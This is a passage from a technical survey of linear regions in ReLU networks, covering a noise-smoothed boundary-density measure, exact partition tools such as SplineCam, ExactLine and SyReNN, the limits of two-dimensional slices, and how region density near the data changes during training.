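f(x) = Σᵢ E[ ‖∇sᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(sᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ],

and the local complexity is again the average over the data. The paper prints the theorem with an approximation sign, but the proof gives an exact equality.

The first factor, the length of the gradient, replaces |w|. When the weighted sum changes steeply with the input, a given amount of noise in the bias moves the boundary only a short distance, so its possible positions lie in a thin band and their density is high.

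The second factor is the probability density of the noisy bias at the value that would put the boundary at x. It depends on how far the pre-activation is from zero. With σ = 0.05, the density is 61% of its maximum when the pre-activation is 0.05, and 1% when the pre-activation is 0.15.

The third factor, 1ᵢ(x), is 1 if the neuron can affect the network's output at x and 0 otherwise. The average E is still needed because noise in earlier layers changes the weighted sums and gradients of deeper neurons.

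The proof uses the co-area formula, which extends the change of variables in the single-neuron example to higher dimensions. Imagine giving one neuron every possible bias in turn. For each value b, the boundary is the set of inputs where s(x) = b, and these sets fill the input space like contour lines on a map. The contours between b and b + db form a layer of thickness db/‖∇s‖, since contours lie closer together where the slope is steep. The volume of a thin layer is its area times its thickness, so area × db equals ‖∇s‖ × volume. Weighting each contour by the probability density of its bias and adding them all up gives

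∫ ρ(b) · (area of contour b inside K) db = ∫ over K of ‖∇s(x)‖ · ρ(s(x)) dx

for any bounded part K of the input space. The left-hand side is the neuron's expected boundary area in K. Shrinking K down to x gives the neuron's share of f(x). These shares can simply be added up, because the boundaries of two neurons almost never overlap in more than a set of zero area, such as the point where two lines cross.

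Hanin and Rolnick developed this approach in their 2019 paper on the complexity of linear regions and proved the corresponding formula for the expected boundary area in a fixed part of the input space. Their weights are also random, as they are before training, so the result describes a typical network of a given shape. Patel and Montúfar keep one network's trained weights and focus on inputs that occur in the data.

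Hanin and Rolnick's theorem also covers other piecewise-linear activation functions, with one term for each breakpoint. If none of the pieces is flat, every neuron can affect the output, so the third factor is unnecessary. Leaky ReLU is an example, because it shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

### Neurons that cannot affect the output

The third factor matters when later neurons keep an earlier neuron's switch from affecting the output. In a chain of two neurons with the output max(0, max(0, 2x − 1) − 1), the first neuron switches at x = 0.5. The second neuron is off there, so the output is 0 on both sides and its slope does not change. The slope changes only at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on.

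With σ = 0.5, the first neuron's switch is visible only if the noise lowers the second neuron's bias from 1 to below 0, a drop of more than two standard deviations. The probability of this is about 2.3%, so the third factor reduces the first neuron's contribution to the density at x = 0.5 from 1.60 to about 0.04.

This kind of blocking is rare in wide networks. In a fully connected network, it happens only if every neuron in some later layer is off. With random starting weights, each neuron is off with probability ½, so a layer of n neurons is entirely off with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten neurons. Özkan and Hirsch used this to prove that, for random networks with one input, the number of switches that have no effect on the output becomes negligible as the layers get wider. They calculated the expected number of switches with a version of the Kac–Rice formula, which gives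 the average number of zeros of a random function.

Training makes the weights less random, so blocked neurons could become more common. Patel and Montúfar checked this in two MNIST networks of depth 4 and found no blocked neurons in the wider one at any point in training.

A neuron can also have a tiny but nonzero influence on the output. The single-neuron formula does not include the output weight v, so adding noise to the biases does not answer Gamba and colleagues' objection to counting regions. They suggested giving less weight to redundant regions.

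### One function, many densities

The smoothed density also depends on how a network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change the function. If we double a ReLU neuron's w and bias, its output doubles. Halving v then restores the original function.

The table applies the single-neuron formula to three versions of max(0, 2x − 1), all with σ = 0.5. This calculation follows from Theorem 2 but is not one of the paper's examples.

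| w | Bias | Output weight v | Density at x = 0.5 | Density at x = 0.75 | Density at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.19 | 0.43 | 0.001 |

Without noise, the breakpoint is at x = 0.5 in every row. The same noise moves it less when w is larger, so doubling w and the bias has the same effect on the density as halving σ. This raises the density at inputs where the pre-activation stays within σ of zero and lowers it where the pre-activation is already further away. If we instead scale w and the bias towards zero and increase v to keep the function the same, the density approaches zero at every input.

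Averaging over the data removes this problem only if the data are spread evenly around the boundary. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average density is 0.95 when w = 2 and 1.00 when w = 4. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the same increase in w lowers the average density from 0.23 to 0.003. The second case is more like what Humayun and colleagues report late in training, when a classifier's training examples lie well away from the boundaries.

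A difference in density between two networks may therefore reflect only the scale of their weights. For example, Patel and Montúfar trained networks from starting weights at one, two and three times the usual scale. With the same σ for every network, the heights of their density curves are not directly comparable.

The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints of a single network, because its weights change during training. If a neuron's weights and bias grow by the same factor, its boundary stays in place, but the density falls at every input where the pre-activation is more than σ from zero. A fall in the smoothed density late in training therefore shows that boundaries have moved away from the data only if growing weights cannot explain it.

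One remedy would be to make the noise in each bias proportional to the length of the neuron's gradient. In the table's three rows, σ would then be 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and all three would have the densities of the second row. In deeper layers the gradient varies from input to input, so the noise would have to vary too.

### Estimating the density

To estimate f(x), Patel and Montúfar draw several sets of noisy biases. For each set, they compute the weighted sum and gradient of every neuron at x, multiply the gradient's length by the bias density, and add up the results, then average these totals over the sets. They leave out the third factor, and this omission can only make the estimate too high. In their MNIST experiments, they average over test images.

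They tested the method on a network with two inputs, trained to reproduce a greyscale picture of the Stanford Bunny, a standard test object in computer graphics. They drew the network's exact partition next to a map of the estimated density with σ = 0.05. The density was high where the boundaries were crowded. They also drew maps with σ = 0.025 and σ = 0.1. A larger σ spreads each boundary over a wider band, so neighbouring boundaries blend together.

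These maps support interpreting f(x) as a density of boundaries, but the comparison is by eye and covers one small network. It does not show how much a training curve for an image classifier would depend on σ.

Patel and Montúfar also tried leaving out the bias density, which reduces the estimate to the average of Σᵢ ‖∇sᵢ(x)‖, and the map still resembled the partition. They tried this because several of their theoretical results, including a bound that links the density to total variation, depend only on gradient lengths.

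That resemblance must come from the deeper layers. In the first layer, the gradient of a neuron's weighted sum is its weight vector, which is the same at every input. For a network with a single hidden layer, the simplified estimate is therefore the same everywhere and doesn't show where the boundaries are. In deeper layers, the gradients change when earlier neurons switch, so the map can show some of the partition. Using this version to follow training would largely measure how steep the neurons are.

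### Comparison with the crossing count

Researchers use the name "local complexity" for both measures. Fahradyan and colleagues, for instance, use it for the crossing count. Both measure region density near the data, one by moving the input and the other by moving the boundaries.

| | Crossing count | Smoothed density |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | All weights and biases | The weights and the input |
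| Varied | The input, by r along P directions | The biases, by noise of scale σ |
| Added up | Neurons that change sign | Expected boundary area per unit volume |
| Rescaling a neuron without changing the function | No effect | Changes the result |
| Main computation | Forward passes at 2P points | The gradient of every neuron, for each set of noisy biases |

For a neuron in the first layer, changing the bias by δ has the same effect on the pre-activation as moving the input by δ/‖w‖ straight towards or away from the neuron's boundary. Bias noise of scale σ is therefore equivalent to moving the input by about σ/‖w‖. In an MNIST network with the usual random starting weights (He initialization), ‖w‖ is about 1.4 in the first layer, so σ = 0.05 corresponds to a distance of about 0.035.

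By the reasoning in the previous section, the crossing count's 25 random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images reach about 0.08r towards a boundary, or 0.0004 when r = 0.005. The smoothed density covers distances almost 90 times as long at these settings.

If the boundaries near the data are spread evenly over both distances, the expected crossing count is roughly twice its reach times the density, so the two measures should rise and fall together. Humayun and colleagues found a late fall in the crossing count on MNIST, and Patel and Montúfar found one in the smoothed density, although the two studies used different starting weights.

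The two measures can give different results when a boundary moves through distances where only one of them is sensitive. Suppose the boundary of a first-layer neuron with ‖w‖ = 1.4 moves from 0.0002 to 0.01 away from an image. The neuron will usually drop out of the crossing count, but its contribution to the smoothed density falls by only 4%. If the boundary then moves to 0.1 away, that contribution falls by a further 98%, while the crossing count stays the same. Such a wide range of distances is realistic, since Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from an input to the nearest boundary in a small MNIST network varied over many orders of magnitude, both before and after training.

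Growing weights can also make the two measures diverge, because they change the smoothed density even when the boundaries and the crossing count stay the same. Computing both measures at the same checkpoints, with the radius and the noise set to reach similar distances, would help distinguish the effects of moving boundaries from those of growing weights.

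## Drawing the exact partition on a two-dimensional slice

The crossing count and the smoothed density each reduce the partition near an input to a single number. To see the boundaries themselves, researchers take a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space and compute every region on it. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known tool for this, also called SplineCam.

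### Choosing the slice

Three images p₁, p₂ and p₃ determine a plane, provided they do not lie on one line. To put coordinates on the plane, take p₁ as the origin. Let u be the direction from p₁ to p₂, and let v be the direction in the plane at right angles to u, both scaled to length 1. The point (s, t) on the slice then corresponds to the input

x = p₁ + s·u + t·v.

Distances on the slice equal distances in the input space, so if the first two images are 10 apart, p₂ is at (10, 0).

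With this substitution, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation w·x + b becomes

(w·u)s + (w·v)t + (w·p₁ + b).

This is the pre-activation of a neuron with two inputs, s and t, and its boundary on the slice is a straight line. The later layers stay the same, so a network restricted to a slice is a ReLU network with two inputs, however many pixels the images have.

A slice through three training images of different classes usually contains part of the decision boundary. To measure region density around a single image, Humayun and colleagues instead centre a small square on it and choose u and v at random.

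The number of regions depends heavily on the window's position. Humayun and colleagues (2024) compared four windows of equal area on the same MNIST network late in training. The two near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

### How SplineCam finds the regions

SplineCam starts with a polygon on the slice, usually a square, and adds the network's layers one at a time.

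1. Find the first-layer boundaries that cross the polygon. Compute the points where these lines meet each other and where they meet the polygon's sides.
2. Build a graph whose nodes are these points and the polygon's corners. Sort the nodes along each line and each side, and join neighbours with an edge.
3. Find the smallest closed loops (cycles) in the graph, which are the outlines of the regions. Start with an edge on the polygon's rim. Use breadth-first search, which finds the path with the fewest edges, to get from one end of this edge to the other without using the edge itself. The path and the edge together enclose a region. Repeat this from the other side of each interior edge on the path, until the search has used every interior edge once in each direction.
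4. In each region, take one point and record which neurons are on. This gives the affine function that the layers so far compute there. Substitute it into the pre-activations of the next layer, whose boundaries are then straight lines within the region.
5. Treat each region as a new polygon, and repeat the steps with these lines until there are no hidden layers left.
6. Extract the decision boundary. If the sign of a single output separates two classes, the boundary within each region is the part of the line "output = 0" that lies inside it.

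With more than two classes, one can draw the lines where two classes have equal scores. Some of these lines are not decision boundaries, because a third class may score higher there.

For example, on the square with corners (±1, ±1), two first-layer neurons with pre-activations s and t have the two axes as their boundaries, which cross at the centre. The graph has nine nodes: the four corners, the midpoints of the four sides, and the centre. It has four edges along the axes and eight along the rim.

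The search starts with the left half of the bottom side, from (−1, −1) to (0, −1). The shortest path back to (−1, −1) runs through the centre and (−1, 0) and takes three edges, while going round the rim would take seven. This path and the starting edge enclose the bottom-left quarter. The search then starts again from the other side of that quarter's two interior edges and finds the bottom-right and top-left quarters. Their remaining interior edges lead to the top-right quarter, which makes four regions.

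Now add a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation z = max(0, s) + 2·max(0, t) − ½.

| Quarter | First-layer neurons | z in this quarter | Boundary of the new neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | on, on | s + 2t − ½ | from (½, 0) to (0, ¼) |
| Bottom right | on, off | s − ½ | from (½, 0) to (½, −1) |
| Top left | off, on | 2t − ½ | from (0, ¼) to (−1, ¼) |
| Bottom left | off, off | −½ | none |

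The three segments join into one bent line that splits three of the quarters in two, making seven regions in total. If z were the network's output instead of a hidden neuron, the bent line would be the decision boundary, and the number of regions would stay at four.

### Run times and supported networks

In a plane, n lines cross at no more than n(n − 1)/2 points, so the work for one layer grows roughly with the square of its width. For a random layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds, about a quarter of the maximum of 500,501 that 1,000 lines can form.

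Regions take much longer to compute in large networks. For VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier with 138 million parameters, Humayun and colleagues report about seven minutes for 1,000 regions, roughly 400 times as long per region. SplineCam was faster on a smaller convolutional network that separates photographs of tabby cats from those of Egyptian cats, finding between 60,455 and 119,895 regions in 5 to 14 minutes on three large slices. These times come from a machine with eight 48 GB graphics cards. For VGG11, the time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice.

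SplineCam handles fully connected layers, convolutional layers and skip connections, which feed an earlier layer's output into a later one. The activation function must be piecewise linear, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU or the absolute value. In principle the method also covers max pooling, which outputs the largest of several neighbouring values. But according to the supplement to *SplineCam*, the VGG11 and VGG16 networks in the experiments used average pooling and convolutions that skip positions instead of max pooling, so the results are for modified versions of these networks.

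The partition is exact up to rounding errors. SplineCam solves many systems of linear equations, mostly using 64-bit numbers to keep these errors small, which takes a lot of memory in large convolutional layers. Before computing the partition, the code can check that its matrix version of the network gives the same outputs as the original on random inputs.

Humayun and colleagues also used SplineCam to compare architectures on the same slice. A fully connected network trained on MNIST had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with fewer parameters (39,780 against 44,860) had 8,814. Each position where a convolutional layer applies a filter acts as a separate neuron with its own boundary, so the number of neurons is a better guide to the number of regions than the number of parameters is. The average region had four corners in every network they compared, which fits the limit of 2d neighbours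 per region that Gaines and Bi proved, since d is 2 on a slice.

### Other exact methods

The simplest slice is a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, which finds every breakpoint between two inputs. If a pre-activation changes affinely from p to q along a segment, and p and q have opposite signs, it crosses zero at the fraction p/(p − q) of the way along. ExactLine computes these fractions for all the neurons in a layer, sorts them, splits the segment at those points, and repeats the process on each piece for the next layer.

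Their example is a network that assesses loan applications from a person's age and income. A 20-year-old applicant earns $30,000 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. One neuron's pre-activation is −1.7 × age + income + 3, with income in thousands. Along the straight line between these two points, it rises from −1 to 2, so it is zero a third of the way along. The other neuron's pre-activation is 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3, which falls from 4 to −2 and is zero two thirds of the way along. These zeros split the line into three pieces, at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔.

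ExactLine often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons, and it also handles max pooling and batch normalization. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. On one line, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of "weak left" advice that evenly spaced sample points had missed.

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extended the method to polygons. It computed the exact geometry of networks, including ones with convolutional layers, on two-dimensional slices two years before SplineCam, which Humayun and colleagues call the first provably exact method for computing a network's geometry over a chosen region. SyReNN stores each region as a list of corners and computes the next layer's pre-activations at each corner. If a neuron is positive at one corner and negative at another, SyReNN cuts the polygon in two along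 the neuron's boundary, so it doesn't need to search for cycles. On eight slices of the collision-avoidance network, it found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions in 10 to 13 seconds, using 16 processor cores.

SplineCam and SyReNN both process each region separately, which duplicates work. When a new boundary crosses an edge between two regions, both regions need the same new corner. In D dimensions, up to 2^(D−1) regions share an edge and need that corner. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids this by storing only corners and edges. For each neuron, the method has five steps:

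1. Run the network on all the corners found so far.
2. Record the sign of the neuron's pre-activation at each corner.
3. Find the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. Split each of these edges at the point where the pre-activation is zero.
5. Join new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

All of this can run on a GPU. In tests on two-dimensional slices, the method was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, which Berzins attributes to SplineCam's use of graph structures on the CPU.

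Edge subdivision does not produce a list of regions, and assembling one in higher dimensions takes considerable extra time and memory. On a slice, Euler's formula for planar graphs gives the number of regions as the number of edges minus the number of corners, plus 1. For the square with two crossing lines, this is 12 − 9 + 1 = 4. Berzins left architectures other than fully connected networks largely to future work, so the benchmark does not show how the method compares with SplineCam on a convolutional image classifier.

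In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) instead go through possible on/off lists layer by layer, write down the inequalities that each list requires, and drop a list when no input can satisfy them. This covers the whole input space, so they don't need to choose a polygon. However, the search considers every combination of states within a layer, which is 32 combinations for 5 neurons and 2²⁰⁰ for 200.

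Their drawings therefore show small networks with two inputs. In random networks with six layers of five neurons, they found an average of 207 regions with skip connections and 118 without. *Hyperlyve* (2026) also uses exact enumeration, run in parallel, to certify Lyapunov stability, a guarantee that a system stays close to its resting point.

### Grid maps

Exact methods do not work for networks with smooth activation functions, but a grid map can still show where pre-activations change sign. To make one, researchers place a grid of points on the slice, compute the crossing count at each point, and colour the point by its count.

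Humayun and colleagues did this for their GPT model, which uses GELU. They chose planes that each pass through three of the vectors that represent text, and computed the count on a 512 × 512 grid, separately for each of the model's 12 blocks. With the usual 50 sample points around each grid point, such a map takes about 13 million forward passes. They compared maps from before and after the late drop in the crossing count.

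The radius r has to suit the grid spacing. In the test on a network with two inputs, neighbouring grid points were 0.067 apart. At the smallest radius, 0.05, the sample points reached at least 0.035 towards a boundary, just over half the spacing, so no first-layer boundary could pass between grid points undetected. At the largest radius, 1, each neighbourhood was about 30 grid steps across, which explains why the picture blurred.

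In high-dimensional spaces, a grid map is better read as a map of boundary density than as a drawing of individual boundaries. On MNIST, the crossing count at the usual settings detects only boundaries within about 0.0004 of a grid point, while a 512 × 512 grid over a slice 10 units wide has a spacing of about 0.02. Most boundaries would therefore pass between grid points undetected, but counts would still be higher where boundaries are crowded.

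Another kind of map takes less computation because it records only the activation pattern at each grid point, giving each pattern its own colour. Berzins points out that the number of patterns found this way is a lower bound on the number of regions, because the grid can miss small ones.

### What a slice can miss

Most points on a plane through three images do not look like real images. Each point is a weighted sum of the three, with weights that add up to 1. At the center of the triangle formed by the three images, they are superimposed, each at a third of its brightness. Outside the triangle, at least one weight is negative, so pixel values can fall below 0 or rise above their maximum. The supplement to *SplineCam* shows inputs on the decision boundary between the two cat breeds, and they are visibly blends of the three photographs that define the slice. Such a boundary describes how the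 network classifies blends, and it might not pass near any photograph of a cat that is hard to classify.

A slice through the data also does not determine how the network behaves just outside the slice. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), the training points form two circles in one plane of a three-dimensional space. Cross-sections above and below that plane show decision boundaries extending in directions where there are no data. A picture of the plane alone would not show these extensions, even though it would contain every training point.

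A neuron boundary can be close to an image and not appear on the slice. Suppose the image is at the origin and the slice is the plane y = 0, with coordinates s and t. The boundary y = 0.01 is only 0.01 from the image, but it is parallel to the slice, so it doesn't appear there. If we tilt the boundary slightly, to y + 0.1s = 0.01, it appears on the slice as the line s = 0.1, which is about ten times as far from the image as the boundary itself.

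In high dimensions, a slice typically exaggerates the distance from the image to a boundary. The distance to a neuron's line on the slice is |z| divided by the length of (w·u, w·v), while the true distance is |z| divided by the length of w. If u and v are random directions in D dimensions, the length of (w·u, w·v) is typically about √(2/D) times the length of w. On MNIST, boundaries therefore appear about √(784/2) ≈ 20 times too far away. A boundary 0.01 from the image usually crosses the slice around 0.2 away, outside a square that extends 0.1 to each side. An empty area around an image on a random slice is therefore weak evidence that no boundary is near. A slice through training images may exaggerate less, because training can align the neurons' weights with differences between the images.

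The region count on a slice can also be far lower than the count for the whole input space. A single layer of 22 neurons can divide a 784-dimensional space into 2²² regions, or about 4.2 million, but 22 lines divide a plane into at most 254. Berzins cites an MNIST network with only 22 hidden neurons whose regions took tens of hours to count. Edge subdivision also becomes impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks, because the number of regions grows with dimension. Slice counts are still useful for comparing networks or checkpoints on the same window, as in the architecture comparison above.

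Measurements around a single image may depend on the slice's orientation. The supplement to *SplineCam* describes a test with VGG11 and five training images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Around each image, SplineCam computed the partition on 20 randomly oriented squares of area 0.005. For each image, the standard deviation of the average region area across squares was 13 to 30 times smaller than the standard deviation of individual region areas within the square where they varied most. Humayun and colleagues concluded that a single slice might be enough.

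This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because averages vary less than individual values. If a square contains a few hundred regions and their areas are roughly independent, averaging alone would make the variation about 20 times smaller. The variation between squares should instead be compared with the average areas themselves, which the supplement does not give.

The squares were also very small, extending only 0.035 to either side of the image. TinyImageNet images consist of 12,288 numbers, so boundaries appear about 78 times farther away in a random slice than they really are. The squares would therefore typically show only boundaries within roughly 0.0005 of an image.

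All 20 orientations were also random, unlike the directions an attacker chooses. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to compare lines from MNIST images towards adversarial examples with lines in random directions. In a normally trained network, the lines towards adversarial examples typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length. Random slices can therefore give very similar results and still underestimate how many boundaries lie in the directions an attack would take.

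## How region density near the data changes during training

Humayun and colleagues tracked how the partition develops by measuring the crossing count at many steps of training. The count typically fell soon after the start, then rose, and fell again late in training. They call these phases the first descent, the ascent and the second descent.

### Three phases on MNIST

Their main example is a fully connected network with four layers of width 200. They trained it on only 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps of 200 images each, or 20,000 passes through the training set. They tracked the average count around the 1,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 points with random pixel values.

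In *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions*, the MNIST networks reached their peak accuracy on both training and test images during the first descent, before the ascent began. During the ascent, the region count rose steeply around the training images and much less around the test images and random points.

In the main example, the second descent began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the training set. The count fell around all three kinds of points, and it fell more around the training images than around the test images. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise at about the same time.

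Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 went through the same phases, but the counts around training and test images were almost identical throughout, and accuracy peaked during the ascent instead of before it. The gap between training and test counts on MNIST may come from the small training set, since a network trained on the same 1,000 images thousands of times can fit boundaries around each of them. In line with this, the ascent gradually disappeared when Humayun and colleagues trained on more MNIST images with correct labels.

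Other phases can be missing too. The first descent did not occur when the starting weights were multiplied by eight, a standard way to produce grokking on MNIST. In narrow networks, the first descent was too small to see because the count was already low at the start. Batch normalization, which rescales pre-activations during training, can weaken or remove the second descent. Some grokking runs had an extra rise just before the network began to generalize. The fall, rise and fall is therefore common in these experiments, but a network can train successfully without going through every phase.

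### Where the boundaries go

The count also fell at random points, where one might expect it to rise if boundaries only moved away from the data. Humayun and colleagues concluded that the boundaries must be gathering somewhere none of their points covered.

A random point looks like static and is typically further from any digit than two digits are from each other. The three sets of points therefore leave out most of the space between digits of different classes, where one would expect the decision boundary to be.

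Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to map the linear regions on a square slice of input space through three training images. During the second descent, the neuron boundaries on this slice crowded along the decision boundary and left large regions around the three images, a movement they called region migration. In a second MNIST network, the regions with the steepest affine functions also lay along the decision boundary. This makes sense if the classifier is nearly flat around its training images, because its output then has to change from one class to another over a short distance.

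The only region counts reported for this effect come from the four equal-area windows described in the previous section. The two windows near the decision boundary had, on average, just over three times as many regions as the two further away.

These counts come from step 95,381 alone, in the second network, whose starting weights were eight times the usual size. At that step, regions were denser near the decision boundary, and the gap is much larger than the differences within each pair. The counts do not show that the regions moved there, because the same windows might have differed just as much at step 1,000. The slices from successive steps do show a change over time, but readers have to judge it by eye, and each slice covers only blends of three images. Counting regions in the same windows at many steps, for many sets of images and several training runs, would be a much stronger test.

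In Humayun and colleagues' grid maps of their GPT model, crossing counts were very high close to the training points after 197 steps, at the peak of the ascent. After 372,759 steps, they were concentrated away from those points, especially in the deeper layers. The maps support the claim that region boundaries moved away from the data, but not that they moved toward a decision boundary, because the maps do not mark one.

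In a six-layer MNIST network, the deeper layers contributed most of the region boundaries that crowded along the decision boundary. Boundaries from deeper neurons can bend to follow a curved decision boundary, unlike the flat boundaries of first-layer neurons.

Region boundaries can keep moving after they migrate away from the data. In Humayun and colleagues' animation of one training run, the partition switches periodically between different arrangements during the second descent. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons that learned to tell 3s from 5s, in which the activation patterns of some images were still changing near the end of training. Each change means that a neuron boundary passed over the image, so a low average density does not rule out frequent crossings at individual images.

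### Switches within and between classes

Özkan and Hirsch provide better evidence that training redistributes boundaries. They counted how many times neurons switch along straight segments between data points, and compared segments within a class with segments between classes.

The data describe 569 samples of breast tissue, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei and a label, malignant or benign. The experiment used four kinds of segments: between two malignant samples, between two benign samples, between one of each, and between two random points on a similar scale to the data. The samples at the ends were not in the training set. The experiment used the same segments before and after training, and the method found every switch exactly.

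Before training, the weights are random, and a formula predicts the counts. Let h be the distance from the origin to the line that contains the segment. Let s₀ and s₁ be the positions of the segment's ends along this line, measured from the point closest to the origin. In a layer of n neurons, the expected number of switches is about

(n/π) · [arctan(s₁/D) − arctan(s₀/D)], where D² = h² + A/B.

Here A is the variance of a neuron's pre-activation at the origin, and B is the variance of its slope along the line. Both depend on the scale of the starting weights and biases.

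In the first layer, a pre-activation along the line has the form U + V·s, where U and V are independent Gaussian random numbers. It is zero at s = −U/V, which follows a Cauchy distribution, so the probability that the zero falls between s₀ and s₁ is the difference of arctangents divided by π. This formula is exact for the first layer and an approximation for deeper layers, where it improves as the layers get wider.

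The expression in square brackets is the angle that the segment spans when seen from a distance D. If the angle is 90 degrees, the expected number of switches is half the number of neurons. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the formula predicted 47.1 switches between two malignant samples, and Özkan and Hirsch measured 46.5. Between samples of different classes, it predicted 71.0 and they measured 70.6. These predictions correspond to average angles of about 66 and 100 degrees. Even before training, then, more neurons switch between samples of different classes than between two malignant samples, because of where the samples lie.

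Özkan and Hirsch then trained the networks for 300 passes, using ten splits of the data into training and test sets and five random starts for each split. The networks reached about 97% test accuracy. The table shows the average percentage change in the number of switches.

| Segments | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Layer 1 of three | Layer 2 of three | Layer 3 of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
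| Malignant to malignant | −24.1 | −27.3 | −7.7 | −27.1 | −48.5 |
| Benign to benign | −22.5 | −25.9 | −7.6 | −26.1 | −45.1 |
| Malignant to benign | +18.6 | +15.5 | +7.6 | +10.1 | +30.5 |
| Random to random | −4.3 | −9.2 | 0.0 | −10.4 | −17.7 |

The total for segments between real samples moved in the same direction in all 50 runs of both networks. The changes were largest in the last layer, which fits the slices of the six-layer MNIST network. The small fall between random points also fits Humayun and colleagues' finding that density falls there.

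A segment between points of different classes usually has to cross the decision boundary, so the extra switches may well be concentrated near it. But the count does not show where on the segment they occur, and the main experiment uses one small dataset.

The timing is quite different from the MNIST results. In a separate run of the two-layer network, Özkan and Hirsch followed the counts for 600 passes.

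| Passes | Malignant to malignant | Malignant to benign | Random to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 70.7 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 38.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 34.9 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| 300 | 34.0 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| 600 | 33.7 | 86.1 | 58.5 |

The within-class count fell steadily, with more than half of the fall in the first 20 passes, each a single training step. Boundaries can therefore shift from within classes to between them almost as soon as training starts, without an earlier ascent. A segment spans a much greater distance than the neighbourhoods in the crossing count, so the density immediately around the samples could still have gone through the three phases.

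### The 2019 measurements and the length of training

In their paper on the complexity of linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick had found a different pattern on MNIST. They measured the distance from each of 10,000 random points to the nearest neuron boundary, using points whose pixels had the same means and variances as the training images. Over 20 epochs, the average distance grew quickly, then shrank more slowly. They got similar results when they measured from training or test images.

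Hanin and Rolnick saw the same sequence in other measurements. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions dipped early in training and then recovered. On a plane through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2, the regions first expanded and then contracted. They speculated that regions grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink when it starts to memorize individual images. But they stressed that all these quantities stayed fairly close to their starting values.

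A growing distance to the nearest boundary suggests a falling density, so their results look like the first descent and the ascent without the second descent. The simplest explanation is that they stopped training too early. Zhu and colleagues also trained for only 20 passes. Their upper bound on the number of regions fell and then rose, while the average distance to the nearest boundary again grew and then shrank. They ran the experiment ten times and tried a much smaller learning rate, with similar results.

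| Study | Data | Passes | What happened near the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | MNIST | 20 | Distance to nearest boundary rose, then fell |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 shrunken MNIST images | 20 | Bound on number of regions fell, then rose |
| Humayun and colleagues | 1,000 MNIST images | 20,000 | Crossing count fell, rose, then fell from about pass 2,000 |

Counting passes makes the comparison unfair when the training sets differ in size. Hanin and Rolnick's 20 passes through all 60,000 MNIST images amount to 1.2 million image presentations, while Humayun and colleagues' network had processed about 2 million when its second descent began. With batches of 128, a common size, 20 passes would take about 9,400 steps, just short of the 10,000 at which that descent began. By any of these measures, Hanin and Rolnick would have stopped training too early to see a second descent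 that started at the same point.

Shorter training is therefore a plausible explanation, but the second descent might not have started at the same point in Hanin and Rolnick's networks. Humayun and colleagues found that it came earlier with more training data, and Hanin and Rolnick presumably had 60 times as much. The studies also measured different things. The distance to the nearest boundary depends on a single neuron at each point, so it can shrink while most other boundaries move away. Continuing Hanin and Rolnick's runs for 100,000 steps and recording both measures would settle the question.

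*The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) repeats the counts along lines in a longer experiment, training networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons for 100 passes through the data. The number of regions on a line stayed close to the number of neurons throughout. This does not show whether density near the data changed, because most of each line is far from any training example. Boundaries could move from one part of the line to another without changing the total, much as they moved from within-class to between-class segments in Özkan and Hirsch's networks.

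### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the data change as the network improves. A policy network receives the current state, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network to collect more reward, and the new actions lead to new states.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested whether regions become denser along the states that a good policy visits often. One might expect this because smaller regions allow finer control. The tests used four simulated movement tasks and 18 network sizes. To measure density, the researchers joined successive states with straight lines, counted every crossing from one region to another, and divided the count by the number of neurons and the length of the path.

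Region density rose gradually by about 50% during training when measured along a fixed path from the fully trained policy. When measured along the path that the policy took at each stage of training, it started high and then fell. The number of region boundaries crossed on these paths grew, but the paths' length grew faster. For example, if crossings triple while the path becomes six times as long, the density halves without any boundary moving away.

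Patel and Montúfar cite this study as finding that density decreases during training, but it decreased only along the current paths. Density rose along the fixed path, which is the better comparison with Humayun and colleagues' experiments because it keeps the inputs the same.

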